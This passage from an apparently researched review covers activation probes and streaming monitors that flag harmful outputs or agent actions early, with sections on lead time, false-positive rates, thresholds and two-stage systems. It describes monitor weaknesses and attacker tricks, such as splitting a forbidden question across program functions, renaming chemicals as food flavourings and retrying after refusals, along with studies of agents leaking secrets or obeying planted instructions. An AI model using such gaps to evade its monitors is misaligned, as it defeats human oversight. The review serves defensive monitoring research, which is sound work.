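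In the first experiment, the agent had two tools, bash for running shell commands and an editing tool for replacing text in a file. Over 300 episodes, the agent overwrote existing files in 579 calls, and a probe predicted these with an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out calls. But 561 of the 579 overwrites went through the editing tool, while nearly all the harmless calls went through bash. A scorer given only the identity of the upcoming tool reached 0.959. The probe was therefore mostly detecting tool choice, and the 18 overwrites made through bash were too few to show what else it had learned to detect.

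For the second experiment, Sarfati removed the editing tool, so every change to a file had to go through bash. Sarfati again ran 300 episodes, 200 with instructions to make a fix and 100 with instructions to give a diagnosis without changing any existing files. The agent ran 7,914 commands, of which 546 were overwrites.

Software labeled each command by comparing the project's files after it ran with a snapshot from the start of the episode, so nobody had to judge whether the command was harmful. If any original file had changed or disappeared, the command counted as an overwrite. New files and changes to files the agent had created did not count.

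Removing the editing tool left another possible shortcut. About 91% of the overwrites were Python scripts, compared with roughly half of all commands, so a probe could have scored well by recognising that a Python script was coming. Sarfati therefore paired 544 of the overwrites with harmless commands of the same kind. Each partner came from a different episode, at a similar step and with a prompt of similar length. To do well on these pairs, the probe has to tell a Python script that changes a project file from one that doesn't.

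The linear probe reads one activation at layer 35, at the special token that opens a tool call. At this point the model has started the call but has not written any of the command. Sarfati trained the probe on eight code repositories and tested it once on four others.

On the 350 matched calls from the held-out repositories, the probe's AUROC was 0.986. A control probe that had learned only to tell Python commands from other commands reached 0.65 on the same calls, so the matching seems to have removed most of that shortcut. With a threshold chosen on the training repositories, the main probe flagged 166 of 177 overwrites and 5 of 175 matched harmless commands, which makes it reliable at least for this model and this kind of task.

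A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would often have had nothing to read, because the reasoning block was empty on about half of the turns even though the model ran at its highest reasoning effort. The probe's AUROC was 0.978 on test calls without reasoning. On the 156 test calls with reasoning it was 0.994, compared with 0.893 for Claude Sonnet 5, which read the reasoning and estimated the chance of an overwrite. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, which saw only that reasoning and a short description of the setting, while the probe used an activation that depends on everything in the episode so far.

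The prediction gets worse quickly as the probe reads earlier tokens. Sarfati trained a related probe on the token just before the one that opens the tool call, then applied it further back. Its AUROC was 0.962 one token earlier, 0.919 four tokens earlier and 0.771 sixteen tokens earlier. At 50 tokens a second, sixteen tokens take about a third of a second. Some of the decline may come from using the probe away from the position it was trained on, so a probe trained sixteen tokens back might do better.

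The time between the flag and the finished command depends on the command's length. One overwrite in the test set was 56 tokens long, which takes just over a second at the same speed. A 300-token script would take six seconds. These times don't include any delay from the serving software.

### The intention to edit and the result

The probe's errors suggest that it detects the intention to edit a file, whether or not the edit succeeds. In one episode the agent wrote a Python script to patch a project, but a stray instruction at the top sent the script to the wrong directory. The script crashed and changed nothing, so the file-system label was "harmless". The agent then ran the script again without the stray instruction and overwrote three files. The probe's score for this second attempt was 3.63, far above the threshold of 0.84.

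The crashed attempt was not among the scored calls, but in most of the five false alarms the agent had similarly tried to edit a file and failed. The 11 misses were mostly indirect overwrites. For example, the agent ran a script it had written several turns earlier, and the script changed the file. The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the agent had created itself, which were labeled harmless.

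Tracking an agent's intention is useful for a monitor because an agent that tries to delete a database but mistypes the name is still worth stopping. An operator who only wants to know which files changed would do better to compare snapshots, and Sarfati recommends combining the probe with an exact check of that kind.

The study doesn't show that the probe can predict disobedience. In the episodes that forbade changes, the agent ran 2,110 commands and never overwrote an existing file. The prompt permitted all the overwrites in the second experiment, and an agent that knows it is breaking a rule might produce different activations.

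### Why the warning seldom comes much sooner

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied agents that broke a rule. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like string, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for it over up to 20 rounds of conversation. The first agent often refused for several rounds before giving in. Before each of the first agent's replies or tool calls, a linear probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt.

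On new test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe picked out the call that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.98. Each leaking call was compared only with calls from the same scenario and round, so the probe could not succeed merely by noticing that the other agent had been asking for a long time. Raghav also trained probes to answer the question from further away, and tested them on scenarios that were not in their training data:

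| What the probe predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| This call will leak the secret | 0.96 |
| The next call will leak it | 0.75 |
| A leak will come in this round or the next | 0.67 |
| A leak will come at some point in the episode | 0.53 |

A monitor could therefore stop the leaking call before the model wrote any of it, but it could hardly predict at the start which agents would give in.

Like Sarfati's probe, this one mainly detects an upcoming act and is less sensitive to whether the act is allowed. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged at least 97% of its disclosures, whether or not the rules permitted them. Activations also added little to what a trained text monitor could find. A classifier that counted words in the latest message reached 0.96 on the test episodes. At the last token of a prompt, signals about the request and the answer can be hard to separate, because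 the latest input largely determines what the model does next.

A more basic limit on lead time is that an activation is computed from the tokens so far, so it can't contain the outcome of random picks that the software has yet to make. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much those later picks matter. They replayed agent episodes up to the moment when the agent first read a planted instruction, then let the agent continue from there several times. If the agent obeyed in only some of the runs, no monitor could have predicted the outcome with certainty at that moment.

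Their measure is the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent reads the instruction:

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the chance that the agent obeys from starting point $s$, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall share of runs in which it obeys. Suppose there are two starting points, and the agent obeys 90% of the time from one and 10% of the time from the other. Then $\bar{y}$ is 0.5, the variance of $p(s)$ is 0.16, and $V = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64$. If the agent always obeyed from one and never from the other, $V$ would be 1.

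For the small model Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 when the model acted without writing out its reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first, so with reasoning, much more of the outcome was still undecided when the planted instruction arrived. The decision formed gradually as the model reasoned. On banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what had been undecided, and the first 70% settled 62%. Probes on the activations did not detect the decision earlier than classifiers that read the text.

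Jia and colleagues also found that the layout of a prompt can create an apparent lead time. In the usual layout, the planted instruction comes almost at the end of what the model reads before it acts, and a probe reached its best performance only at the very end. When they moved the descriptions of the agent's tools below the planted instruction, a probe came close to its best performance after only 30% of the text. Testing with that layout would make the warning seem to come much earlier than it would in an ordinary agent.

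Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, confirmed the limit with a different test. They predicted unauthorised actions in pairs of situations that were identical until the agent learned one decisive fact. Before the agent learned it, the predictions were no better than chance. When the agent made its decision, the AUROC was 0.94. Two actions before the decision, while the agent was still writing its plan, monitors that read text did slightly better than those that read activations.

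### Planning in verse

Rhyme tests longer planning because the last word of a line has to fit a sound that came much earlier. The Claude Opus 4.6 description that mentioned a rabbit at a line break was one sign of such a plan. Researchers at Anthropic had studied the same couplet in 2025 in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

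The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model instead wrote a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with the added word. Steering at other tokens had no such effect. The features therefore helped produce the ending, and the plan also shaped the rest of the line. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

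Other models seem to plan less, or in a different place. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on couplets from three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line.

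In *What's the plan?*, by contrast, steering at the end of the first line changed the later rhyme in many models, including small ones. The end of a line can include the rhyming word, which may explain some of the disagreement. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

To give a warning, a monitor only needs to read the coming word from the model's activations. Whether the model uses that information at that position matters little for this purpose, but a great deal for steering. The lead time is still short. A model writing 50 tokens a second finishes the seven-word line ending in "rabbit" in less than a fifth of a second.

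Ordinary prose may offer less warning. When Ma and Rui trained probes to predict future tokens in general text, predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on word frequency. But predicting an exact word is harder than predicting a broad property, and the Sing Team's results suggest that a rising risk of harm can be detectable before any particular harmful word is.

### Harm that emerges gradually

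An overwrite happens in one command, but a harmful answer may begin with background and general advice before giving dangerous instructions. Evaluations of detectors therefore often report how far into the response the first flag comes. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which judges responses as they are generated, caught about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

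Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their detector, TRACE, with their own reproduction of Kelp on InternLM3-8B's responses to requests from the WildGuard dataset. TRACE sorts activations into recurring patterns and can also edit them. Its median first detection came 17.0% of the way through the response, compared with 10.8% for Kelp. In a 400-token answer, the difference is about 25 tokens, or half a second.

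Kelp flagged harmful responses earlier, but it caught 82.4% of them, compared with 87.0% for TRACE. TRACE also flagged more of the safe responses, 8.1% compared with 6.7%. The additional harmful responses that TRACE caught may have shown signs of harm late, which would make its median later even if it were just as fast as Kelp on the rest. Both medians measure the distance from the start of the response, so they don't measure how far ahead of the harm the warning came.

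Nor does the crossing of the threshold mark the token where harm begins. TRACE gives each token $i$ a risk $q_i$ between 0 and 1 and combines them into a running total:

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 - q_i)$$

TRACE raises a flag when the cumulative risk $R_t$ passes 0.5. If every token has a risk of 0.02, this happens at the 35th token, although that token is no riskier than the first. Garg and colleagues point out that TRACE is trained only on labels for whether each complete response was harmful, which don't show where the harm started.

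Smoothing can make the score cross the threshold later. AERIC averages each new score with the previous ones, giving the new score a weight of 0.3. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score rises to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. With a threshold of 0.6, the flag comes two tokens after the jump.

To measure lead time, researchers need to mark the start of the harm separately from the monitor's score. The Sing Team did this by adding one sentence of a response at a time and having a language model judge the text so far. They recorded the start of the first sentence that made the text unsafe. This avoids having to decide whether a single word is harmful, but it can't locate the harm within a sentence. If only the last few words of a 25-token sentence are dangerous, the mark comes almost half a second too early at 50 tokens a second. That error is longer than some of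 the lead times researchers are trying to measure.

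## How many warnings are false?

Early flags are useful only if they are correct often enough for the system to act on them. The relevant measure is precision, the share of flags that are correct. The false-positive rate instead measures the share of harmless cases that are flagged. When harm is rare, a monitor can have a very low false-positive rate and still be wrong almost every time it raises a flag.

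Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
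| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Even for the last monitor, which flags one harmless conversation in ten thousand, slightly more than half of the warnings are false. The table is also optimistic because it assumes 90% recall throughout, and in practice a stricter threshold misses more harm. When Alfano and colleagues tightened the Iris Cyber Probe's threshold from a 5% target to a 1% target, its recall on isolated harmful requests fell from 78.7% to 67.6%.

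With $b$ for the share of cases that are harmful (the base rate), $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, precision is

$$P = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the monitor. If 8% of conversations were harmful instead of 0.01%, the first monitor in the table would have a precision of 89%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors that predict unethical actions before they happen, uses 8% as its realistic base rate. None of the models tested met its fairly lenient standard for an informative monitor, which is to miss at most 25% of bad cases and be correct in at least 70% of flags.

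Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even when many warnings are false. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, the Sing Team let the model Ling-3.0-flash answer prompts freely and scored their probe's verdicts against a majority vote of three other detectors. On one set of prompts, the probe was 98.7% accurate, but its F1 was only 0.54. The team explains that so few answers were unsafe that a handful of false positives or disagreements sharply reduced precision.

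Some of the true flags may also be of little use, because the model would have refused those requests anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) attributes much of this overlap to wording, since both the monitors and the model tend to treat explicit language as a sign of harm. If the model would have refused 80 of the 90 requests behind the true flags, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,000 false flags for every harmful answer it prevented. The paper's tests covered only single requests in English, and the overlap could be smaller in long agent sessions.

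### Checking every token

The table assumes one verdict per conversation, but many probes give a score at every token, and a single high score can stop the answer. If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of causing a flag, and the tokens are independent, the probability of at least one flag in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and a response of 2,000 tokens, this is about 18%, so a monitor that correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless tokens would interrupt almost one in five harmless responses of this length.

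Real tokens are not independent, because neighbouring activations draw on the same context. A word that raises the score at one token often raises it at the next few. Some responses, such as a harmless explanation of how a virus spreads, have many high-scoring tokens, while most have none. If false flags always came in runs of 20 tokens, the same number of wrongly flagged tokens would fall in far fewer responses, and only about 1% of the 2,000-token responses would contain a flag. Gao shows that without any assumption about how tokens are related, the probability that a response contains a false flag can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$, which here means between 0.01% and 20%. The error rate per token is therefore a very poor guide to how many users will be interrupted.

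When a monitor checks an agent once per action, the chance of at least one false flag grows with each action. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one false flag after ten checks and a 64% chance after twenty.

The remedy is to set the threshold on whole conversations or tasks, whichever a false flag would interrupt. Alfano and colleagues set the Iris Cyber Probe's threshold this way, and it then flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had just over a million tokens. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a flag, almost every session longer than 100,000 tokens would have been flagged, so the probe's errors must be much rarer than that, heavily clustered, or both.

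A probe trained only on short texts can work poorly on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that used attention to weight the tokens raised too many false flags on long inputs. The researchers replaced the weighting with rules that pick out the highest-scoring token or short window, which worked better on those inputs.

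### Averaging over tokens

A simple defence against stray high scores is to average them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained its linear probe on the average score of the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k},$$

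where $z_t$ is the score at token $t$ before $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that the threshold is 0, ordinary tokens score −2, and one odd token scores 8. Without averaging, that token raises a flag. With averaging, the score at that point is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, and nothing happens. Four of the 16 tokens would have to score 8 before the average crossed the threshold.

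Cunningham and colleagues also introduced the kind of training penalty that the Iris Cyber Probe uses. This penalty gives the most weight to the highest-scoring parts of a text. They compared versions of the probe on recorded attacks, setting each version's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Averaging and the new penalty each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most.

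### Requiring several segments to agree

Averaging does not help much when the probe has learned to react to the wrong thing. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novelist who asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is too derivative a name for a fictional disease. The request triggered a probe trained the way Cunningham and colleagues describe. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, point out that the training data for such probes already included plenty of harmless biology. They partly blame the training penalty, which concentrates on the highest-scoring windows. A probe can therefore do well in training by detecting one striking word, and the penalty does little to make it take account of the rest of the conversation.

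Their method changes training in two ways. The first is to judge each conversation by its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens instead of letting the top one dominate:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_8} \bar z_t,$$

where $\mathcal{T}_8$ contains the positions of those eight windows. To classify a harmful conversation correctly, the probe now needs high scores in several windows. For a harmless one, it has to keep even the eight most suspicious windows low.

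The second change is a penalty on uneven scores, which applies only to harmless conversations:

$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2).$$

$\mu$ is the average of the window scores, weighted by $p_t$ so that suspicious windows count most. $V$ is zero for a harmless conversation that scores −2 throughout, but large if a single window peaks at 6. Training adds $V$ to the ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.01. Applying $V$ to harmful conversations as well made the probe worse, probably because real evidence of harm can appear in separate places, such as a request and a much later follow-up.

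The requirement for agreement is looser than it sounds because the windows overlap. Eight of them can fit into 23 consecutive tokens, and one extreme token raises the average of every window that contains it. The rule applies only in training. In use, the probe compares a running average with the threshold, as its predecessor does, so any improvement must come from what it learned in training.

The improvement was large at the low false-positive rates that matter most. On biology conversations, He and colleagues report a 35.55% gain in recall over the earlier probe at a 1% false-positive rate. They appear to mean percentage points, because they also describe a rise from 65.35 to 82.15 as a gain of 16.80%. That rise was on a version of AUROC that gives much more weight to low false-positive rates, and most of it came from the eight-window rule, which reached 78.83 without the penalty on uneven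 scores. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, so a developer who compared the two probes on that measure alone would have seen little reason to switch.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. The low-false-positive measure rose by about two to three points on chemistry, and by about one point or less on a general set of high-stakes conversations. Keywords also remained a problem. The researchers wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 alarming biological terms, in settings such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Every probe, as well as a language model they had trained as a classifier, did worse on these than on the main biology tests. The new probe still beat its predecessor, by 1.5 points of AUROC on one model and 2.7 on another. It failed on requests for advice about Plague Inc., a game in which the player spreads a disease. It also still struggles with long conversations between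 experts, where alarming terms appear throughout and many windows therefore score high.

### Errors that depend on the rules

Some alarms count as false only under a particular definition of harm. For example, Sarfati's overwrite probe flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the agent itself had created. Sarfati counted these edits as harmless but treats whether to flag them as a policy question.

The measured false-positive rate can change a great deal depending on whether flagged edits to the agent's own files count as errors. The probe flagged 2.9% of the matched harmless commands. If one harmless command in ten were such an edit, and the probe flagged 60% of those, its false-positive rate would rise to about 8.6%. An operator who wants to review all such edits would count the same flags as correct. Further training can't settle which count is right, so the developer has to decide before the false-positive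 rate is meaningful.

### A threshold from one place, used in another

A threshold is chosen on a sample of harmless cases, and it keeps its false-positive rate only if later traffic resembles that sample. The Iris Cyber Probe's main threshold was meant to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations. It flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.56% of coding sessions. The Sing Team's probe wrongly flagged about 0.01% of answers to ordinary prompts about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. That rate is encouraging for a homework helper, but it would be a poor guide to the number of false flags at a virology institute.

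A threshold set on one dataset can produce fewer or more warnings than intended on another. Cunningham and colleagues set three earlier systems, which used language models to read the text, to flag 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's real traffic, the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that had read planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow false alarms in at most 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculates a probability of less than 0.2% that chance alone would produce even the smaller gap, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold. In two other tests, Gao's activation monitors stayed within the 10% limit.

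Establishing a low false-positive rate also takes many harmless examples. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. The probability that the true false-positive rate is above $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident of a rate below 5%, the operator needs 59 cases. A rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and a rate below 0.01% about 30,000. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent harmless cases for this purpose, too few to support even a 10% limit, so no threshold was set.

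Sarfati recommends choosing the threshold on harmless traffic from the deployment itself, with prompts in the same form. This is good advice, but a new tool or a new group of customers can make the sample outdated. Users and models can also adapt to a monitor, so its measured accuracy may not last.

### What a doubtful flag can justify

Whether to act on a flag depends on what a mistake costs. If acting on a correct flag gains $G$ and acting on a false one costs $C$, acting is worthwhile on average when

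$$P > \frac{C}{G + C}.$$

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates this break-even point for a fairly gentle intervention, inserting a tag into a model's reasoning to mark a step as doubtful. With Llama-3.1-8B, the tag disrupted 13.0% of sound derivations in one mode and 22.8% in another. For the tags to do more good than harm, at least 56.0% of the flags had to be correct in the first mode and 58.9% in the second.

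The monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and 0.9% precision falls far short of that. It raises about 111 false flags for every true one, so an automatic response is worthwhile only if a mistaken intervention does less than 1/111 as much harm as a correct one does good. Ending a conversation might meet that test if it prevents help with a biological weapon, but hardly if it prevents a rude joke. Running a second check does much less harm when the flag is false. In a month-long trial on Anthropic's real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system would have refused only 0.05%. If the probe's flag alone had triggered a refusal, the system would have blocked about a hundred times as many exchanges.

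The less reliable the flag, the milder and more reversible the automatic response should be. A flag that is right 1% of the time can justify holding a command for a second while another monitor checks it, but not closing the user's account or undoing an hour of the agent's work.

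## What can the monitor do without changing the model's activations?

In one test by He and colleagues, a novelist's question about the name "Neo-Ebola" triggered a probe for biological weapons. The harm from that mistake depends on how the system responds. It might write a line in a log that nobody reads, or it might close the conversation and lose an afternoon's work. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most drastic.

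| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log the score | None at first, though someone may later read the conversation | Yes, by deleting the entry |
| Hold the text briefly | A delay, often under a second | Yes, by releasing the text |
| Send it to a stronger check | A slightly longer delay | Yes, if the check clears it |
| Regenerate from an earlier point | A longer wait, and perhaps a worse answer | Yes, if the system kept the first draft |
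| Replace it with a refusal | The answer | Partly: the user can rephrase or appeal |
| Block a tool call | A stalled or failed task | Usually, by running the command later |
| End the session | The conversation and any unfinished work | Only if the system saved its state |

Logging prevents nothing by itself, but it records repeated attempts, and the stronger responses depend on that record. A user who gets a refusal can resend the same request in the hope that the monitor will miss the next answer, and an operator who treats every request as new sets no limit on these retries. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who did this against a monitored video generator. The attacker saw 8.28 harmful frames on average, compared with 2.53 without the retries.

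Regenerating can work because software picks each token partly at random. When the Sing Team continued the answer openings that their probe scored as most dangerous, 43% of the continuations were unsafe, so more than half of the second drafts would have been fine. The system still has to check the new draft and determine how far back to go. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built a monitor that could help locate that point by using sparse-autoencoder features to label the topic of every token as the model writes it. If a telephone company's billing assistant drifted from refunds into legal advice, a system could return to the token where the topic changed and regenerate from there. Mallagundla and Patel tested the labelling but not the regeneration.

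Going back to an earlier token also means deleting the discarded tokens' entries from the key-value cache. Cao and colleagues point out that their generator's cache already contains the harmful material and influences later frames, so a new instruction alone doesn't remove the harm. The same should apply to text, because later tokens also depend on the cached ones.

### A cheap probe and a costlier second check

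In the earlier example of a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the monitor raised about 10,000 false flags. A two-stage system can raise far fewer. A probe that uses little compute screens every conversation, and a model that uses more compute checks only the ones the probe flags.

A flag from the probe now leads to a check instead of a refusal, so the developer can lower the probe's threshold. Suppose this raises the probe's recall from 90% to 98% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, so that the second model has to judge about 50,000 conversations. Suppose it then confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

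| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Probe with the lower threshold | 98 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| After the second model | 93 | about 500 | 16% |

The two-stage system catches slightly more harm than the original monitor and raises a twentieth of the false flags. Its recall and false-positive rate are products,

$$r = r_1 r_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2,$$

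where $r_1$ and $f_1$ belong to the probe, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ are the second model's rates on the conversations that the probe has flagged. Those conversations are harder than average. A model that clears 99% of ordinary harmless text might clear only 90% of the harmless text that fooled a probe, which would leave 5,000 false flags and a precision below 2%. The second model also can't recover the two harmful conversations that the probe missed, because it never reads them.

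### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues designed to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, works in four steps:

1. While Claude writes, a linear probe scores the activations at every token and keeps a running average.
2. If the average stays below a threshold, nothing else happens.
3. If it crosses the threshold, a classifier trained from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the answer so far.
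4. The system combines the two scores, and refuses if the result is too high:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the threshold for refusing is 0. If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −3, the combined score is −0.25 and Claude continues. If the probe's score were 4, the combined score would be 0.85 and the system would refuse, even though the classifier rated the exchange harmless.

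Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helped because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe and the classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone, and also beat combining two text classifiers.

The classifier reads the prompt and the answer together because attackers had learned to make each look harmless on its own. In one attack, they split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. In another, they had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings.

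Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of the system:

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

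The probe accounts for most of the reduction in computing from two-stage checking. The third system used 5.4 times less computing than the second, but a factor of three came from a newer classifier and faster software. Its first stage was still a language model that read every exchange, which took about 77% of the system's computing. Replacing that model with a probe reduced computing by another factor of eight. The researchers estimate that a probe that reads every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate model with four billion parameters.

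In the month-long trial on real traffic, the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged. Some of the refused exchanges may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the share refused is not a false-positive rate.

The evidence on missed attacks is less direct, because Cunningham and colleagues report how often paid attackers broke the finished system, not its recall. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the third system's rate they would have found one or two, so this result doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break. It is good evidence that the finished system, which uses much less compute, is not drastically worse.

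### Google DeepMind's version

Kramár and colleagues developed cyberattack probes for Gemini that read only the user's prompt, so the system can act before the model writes anything. In most of their tests, the researchers used a probe that gives each token a score and a weight, takes a weighted average of the scores over every window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. A single harmful passage can therefore raise a flag even in a million-token prompt.

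The second stage is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge such requests. It runs only on prompts that score between two thresholds. The system accepts prompts below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but a harmless prompt that scores very high is flagged without a second check, so the upper threshold has to be strict.

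The probe and Flash were good at different things:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack prompts detected | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Attacks in very long prompts detected | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Attacks spread over several messages detected | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories detected | 57.5% | 79.4% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

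To compare complete systems, Kramár and colleagues combined all such errors into one weighted error, counting a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A system that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The combination could also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because Flash's answers began to replace the probe's on prompts where the probe was more often right.

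These comparisons are too uncertain to reliably rank most of the settings the researchers tried. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But they warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor, and a second stage doesn't help with an attack that gets a low score from the probe.

### Holding text back

The model keeps writing while a second check runs. A chat service then has to make the user wait or risk showing something harmful, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out.

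*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the wait by checking one sentence while the model writes the next. The model's tokens first go into a buffer that the user can't see. Each time the buffer contains a new complete sentence, a guard model with four billion parameters reads the user's request and the answer up to that point. The user sees each sentence only after the guard clears it, so if the guard rejects the fifth sentence, the user sees only the first four.

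In the timing test, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the total delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because every check except the last finished while the model was still writing the next piece. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote each piece slightly faster than the guard could check it, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds. These figures come from simulated replays, so delays might be longer on a busy server.

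The delay is also more noticeable at the start than you would expect from the total. At 50 tokens a second, the first ten-token piece takes 200 milliseconds to write and another 36 to check. The user therefore waits 236 milliseconds for the first words, which would appear after 20 milliseconds without the check.

The guard processed between 4.67% and 26.69% of the text of harmful responses before stopping them, depending on the benchmark. Stopping early saved an average of 451 tokens per response on the benchmark where it processed the smallest share, and 64 where it processed the largest. It caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences, but it also interrupted 7.41% of safe ones. Some of these benchmarks deliberately include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be lower. If it were the same, few chat services would refuse a request because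 of the guard's flag, though they might use the flag to trigger another check.

SentGuard reads text rather than activations, but the buffer would work equally well with an activation probe because it only needs a decision to release or stop. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads activations. For each new token, it chooses a few of the model's layers to read, updates a running estimate of the risk, and checks the token before releasing it.

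Harmful text can still reach the user even if the monitor checks each token before release. A monitor that decides after every token must do so without the rest of the sentence. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies this as one reason such monitors block sensitive but harmless text. Averaging the scores makes them steadier but delays the flag, so the system has to hold back more text to compensate.

This compromise is unnecessary for some narrow rules that software can check exactly. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), the system holds back the piece of text that would complete a violation, which gives the same result as checking the text in a buffer first. This method can't detect paraphrases.

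### How much harm gets through?

The share of a response that a guard reads before stopping it is a poor measure of protection. A guard can stop an answer after 10% and fail because the dangerous instruction was in the first sentence, or stop it after 90% and still be in time. Exposure instead measures only the harmful output that reaches the user.

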